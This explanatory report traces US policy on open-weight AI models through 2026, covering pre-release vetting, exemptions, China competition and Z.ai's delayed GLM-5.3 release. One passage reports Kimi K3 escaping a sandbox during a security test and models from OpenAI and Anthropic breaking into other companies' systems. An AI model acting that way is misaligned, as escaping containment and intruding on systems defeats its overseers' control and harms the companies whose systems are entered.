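The US government's position on its own companies' open models was stable for about two years. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

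In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies how this would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that companies would volunteer only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though open-weight models might be reviewed later if their abilities jumped.

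This was close to the 2024 advice to leave open models unrestricted and keep monitoring them. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly what it exempted. CAISI and AISI had published their test of Kimi K3 less than two weeks earlier. Their finding that K3 trailed the best closed models fits the exemption, but none of these reports links the finding to the exemption, and K3 is Chinese while the framework was for American models.

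Then the position seemed to shift. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary testing before release. If the report was right, the position changed within nine days, but evidence of the cause is missing.

A security incident may have influenced the White House. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in early August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a test by Frontier Security, an American research company. Frontier had built the test with AISI's free software, without AISI's involvement. If the incident did influence the White House, AISI's decision to share its tools would have had an unplanned effect. But closed models caused worse trouble that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other companies'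 systems, which is a reason to test powerful models of every kind.

Competition with China may also affect officials' positions on open models. In July, when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. Officials who want to stop copying might be stricter with Chinese open models regardless of the safety test results, and the competition also gives them a reason to be more lenient with American ones.

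The wider signals from Washington were mixed. On 20 August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission is hard to read as either support or opposition, because leaving a technology off a list doesn't restrict it.

Among developers, Z.ai made the most obvious change in how it released a model. The technical report for its GLM-4.5, one of the models in the survey by Casper and colleagues, didn't mention staged release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. According to Axios, the company's reason was how good the model had become at finding and exploiting security flaws.

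The two-week delay is short, and once people have the weights, they may be able to remove safeguards Z.ai adds in that time as easily as any others. But the delay gives security partners with early access a head start on fixing flaws. Both AISI and CAISI had published tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, that July, and Z.ai may well have read them. However, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws and had run its own hacking tests, so it didn't need either institute to tell it the model was dangerous.
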